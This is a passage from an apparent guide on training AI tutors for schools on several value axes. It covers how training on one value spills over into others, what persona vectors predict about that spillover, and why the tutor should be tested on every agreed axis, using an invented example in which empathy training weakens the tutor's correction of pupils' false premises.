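| DPO on two different models | 0.89–0.93 |
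| Fine-tuning on two different models | 0.87–0.94 |
| DPO against fine-tuning | 0.58–0.69 |

All the DPO models trained on the same pairs, so a confound in those pairs would appear in every model and raise the first row. The last row is better evidence of real spillover, because DPO used public pairs and fine-tuning used newly written answers. The evidence isn't fully independent, since Qwen-3.6-27B labelled the pairs, wrote the answers and judged the tests.

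Because the correlations between models are high, whatever their cause, a developer can probably look for side effects in a small, cheap model first, provided they will train the large model on the same data by the same method.

### Why descriptions are a poor guide

Training on one axis may change behaviour on another even if stakeholders define the two in unrelated terms. Liu and colleagues tested whether values with more similar descriptions had higher G scores. They converted each description into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar every two lists were. The correlation between this similarity and the G scores was 0.05, so similarity barely predicted the scores.

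Using examples of behaviour raised the correlation substantially. For each value, the researchers collected responses that supported it and responses that opposed it, converted them to numbers with the same software, and took the average difference between the two groups.

The best methods used the model's own activations, as activation steering does, and reached a correlation of 0.45. One of them relies on persona vectors, which, like the directions in CAA, are computed by contrasting responses that support a value with responses that oppose it. If the vectors for two values point in similar directions, training on one value should tend to strengthen the other.

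No method that predicts spillover from similarity could have reached 1, because the similarity between two axes is the same in both directions, while the spillover can differ. For example, training on empathy might greatly reduce correction, while training on correction hardly affects empathy. The researchers put the maximum at 0.89.

A correlation of 0.45 corresponds to about a fifth of the variation in the rankings (0.45² ≈ 0.20). That could help a school decide which side effects to look for first, but it is too weak to replace testing the trained model.

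*may research note*, an earlier and smaller experiment on the same question, used nine prohibitions from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, such as not telling white lies and not affirming delusions. Persona vectors correlated at about 0.32 with the measured spillover, and results from training a different model correlated at about 0.63. This suggests that spillover can be predicted to some extent for values beyond Anthropic's constitution. But nine values give only 72 effects to rank, and these prohibitions also came from developers.

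The result for descriptions may not apply exactly to stakeholders' axes, which are worded more loosely and apply to one setting. Still, the warmth study shows that comparing definitions can mislead. The pilot's definitions of Emotion (compassion towards the user) and Wrong Premise (opposing a false premise) have almost nothing in common, yet warmth training made models worse at opposing false beliefs. A developer should learn more from example interactions, which CALMA already collects, than from the definitions alone.

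Liu and colleagues also used persona vectors to sort 266 values from real conversations with Claude into four groups, which they called attunement, rigor, stewardship and integrity. They then checked whether values in the same group had similar effects in training. The grouping scored 2.61 standard deviations above random groupings, compared with 0.95 and 1.62 for two existing classifications. However, repeating the sorting with a different model produced quite different groups (agreement was 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is identical), so the four groups aren't a reliable way to decide which axes belong together.

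### Training on six values at once

A school will normally want several axes in one tutor. To study combinations, Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 64 sets of six values, with 2,000 preference pairs per value. They calculated each set's coherence, the average similarity between its values' persona vectors. A set of three axes with pairwise similarities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0 would have a coherence of 0.2.

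They then tested how firmly each model kept to its values. For each prompt, they inserted an answer that went against one of the trained values, as if the model had already given it, and added the user reply "Tell me more." A robust model returns to its trained values instead of continuing the bad answer.

Models trained on more coherent sets were more robust, with a correlation of 0.43 when the researchers calculated coherence from persona vectors. When they calculated it from written descriptions, the correlation was 0.12, which could easily be chance. Coherence calculated from persona vectors correlated more strongly with two other measures of robustness, at 0.58 and 0.62.

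One possible reason is that datasets for similar values reinforce each other. If three of the six values reward plain speaking, 6,000 pairs train the model to speak plainly. The experiment doesn't test this, and a correlation across 64 sets can't show that coherence itself makes a model robust.

A school also shouldn't drop an axis just to make its list more coherent. Six kinds of politeness would probably form a very coherent list, but a tutor trained on them might never correct a mistake. If coherence is low, the school should instead test more carefully, or collect more pairs for an axis that seems to conflict with the others.

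### Testing the tutor on every agreed axis

A school needs to test the tutor on every axis its stakeholders agreed on, including those with no training data, and compare the results from before and after training. In this invented example, the school trained the tutor on two axes and tested it on four.

| Axis | In training | Score before | Score after | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Yes | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
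| Source | Yes | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Cultural Context | No | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Wrong Premise | No | 0.80 | 0.56 | −0.30 |

The average score rises from 0.58 to 0.63 despite the fall in Wrong Premise, so a school that looked only at the average would call the training a success. The weights in a combined reward don't prevent such a fall, because they apply only to the axes the reward includes. To find out whether the empathy data or the source data caused it, the developer could train one version of the tutor on each dataset and test both.

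The test prompts should be ones where the axes are likely to conflict. In the warmth study, the gaps were largest when users were sad or stated a false belief, so a plain question about Waterloo would reveal less than one from an upset pupil who is sure that Napoleon won. Teachers who know their pupils are well placed to write such prompts.

If a school tests all 17 axes from the pilot at the usual 5% significance threshold, it should expect about one to appear to change by chance, even if training had no effect. It should repeat the test with new prompts before acting on a single surprising result.

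If the fall in Wrong Premise is real, the developer can check the empathy pairs for a confound, then add pairs in which both answers are equally warm but only one corrects the pupil. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on warm but honest disagreement, such as responses from skilled therapists, though they haven't tested whether this preserves both warmth and honesty. The new pairs could also have side effects, so the school would need to rerun all the tests. If the trade-off remains, the developer should take the results back to the stakeholders, who agreed that both axes matter but probably never discussed how many uncorrected mistakes they would accept for a kinder tutor.
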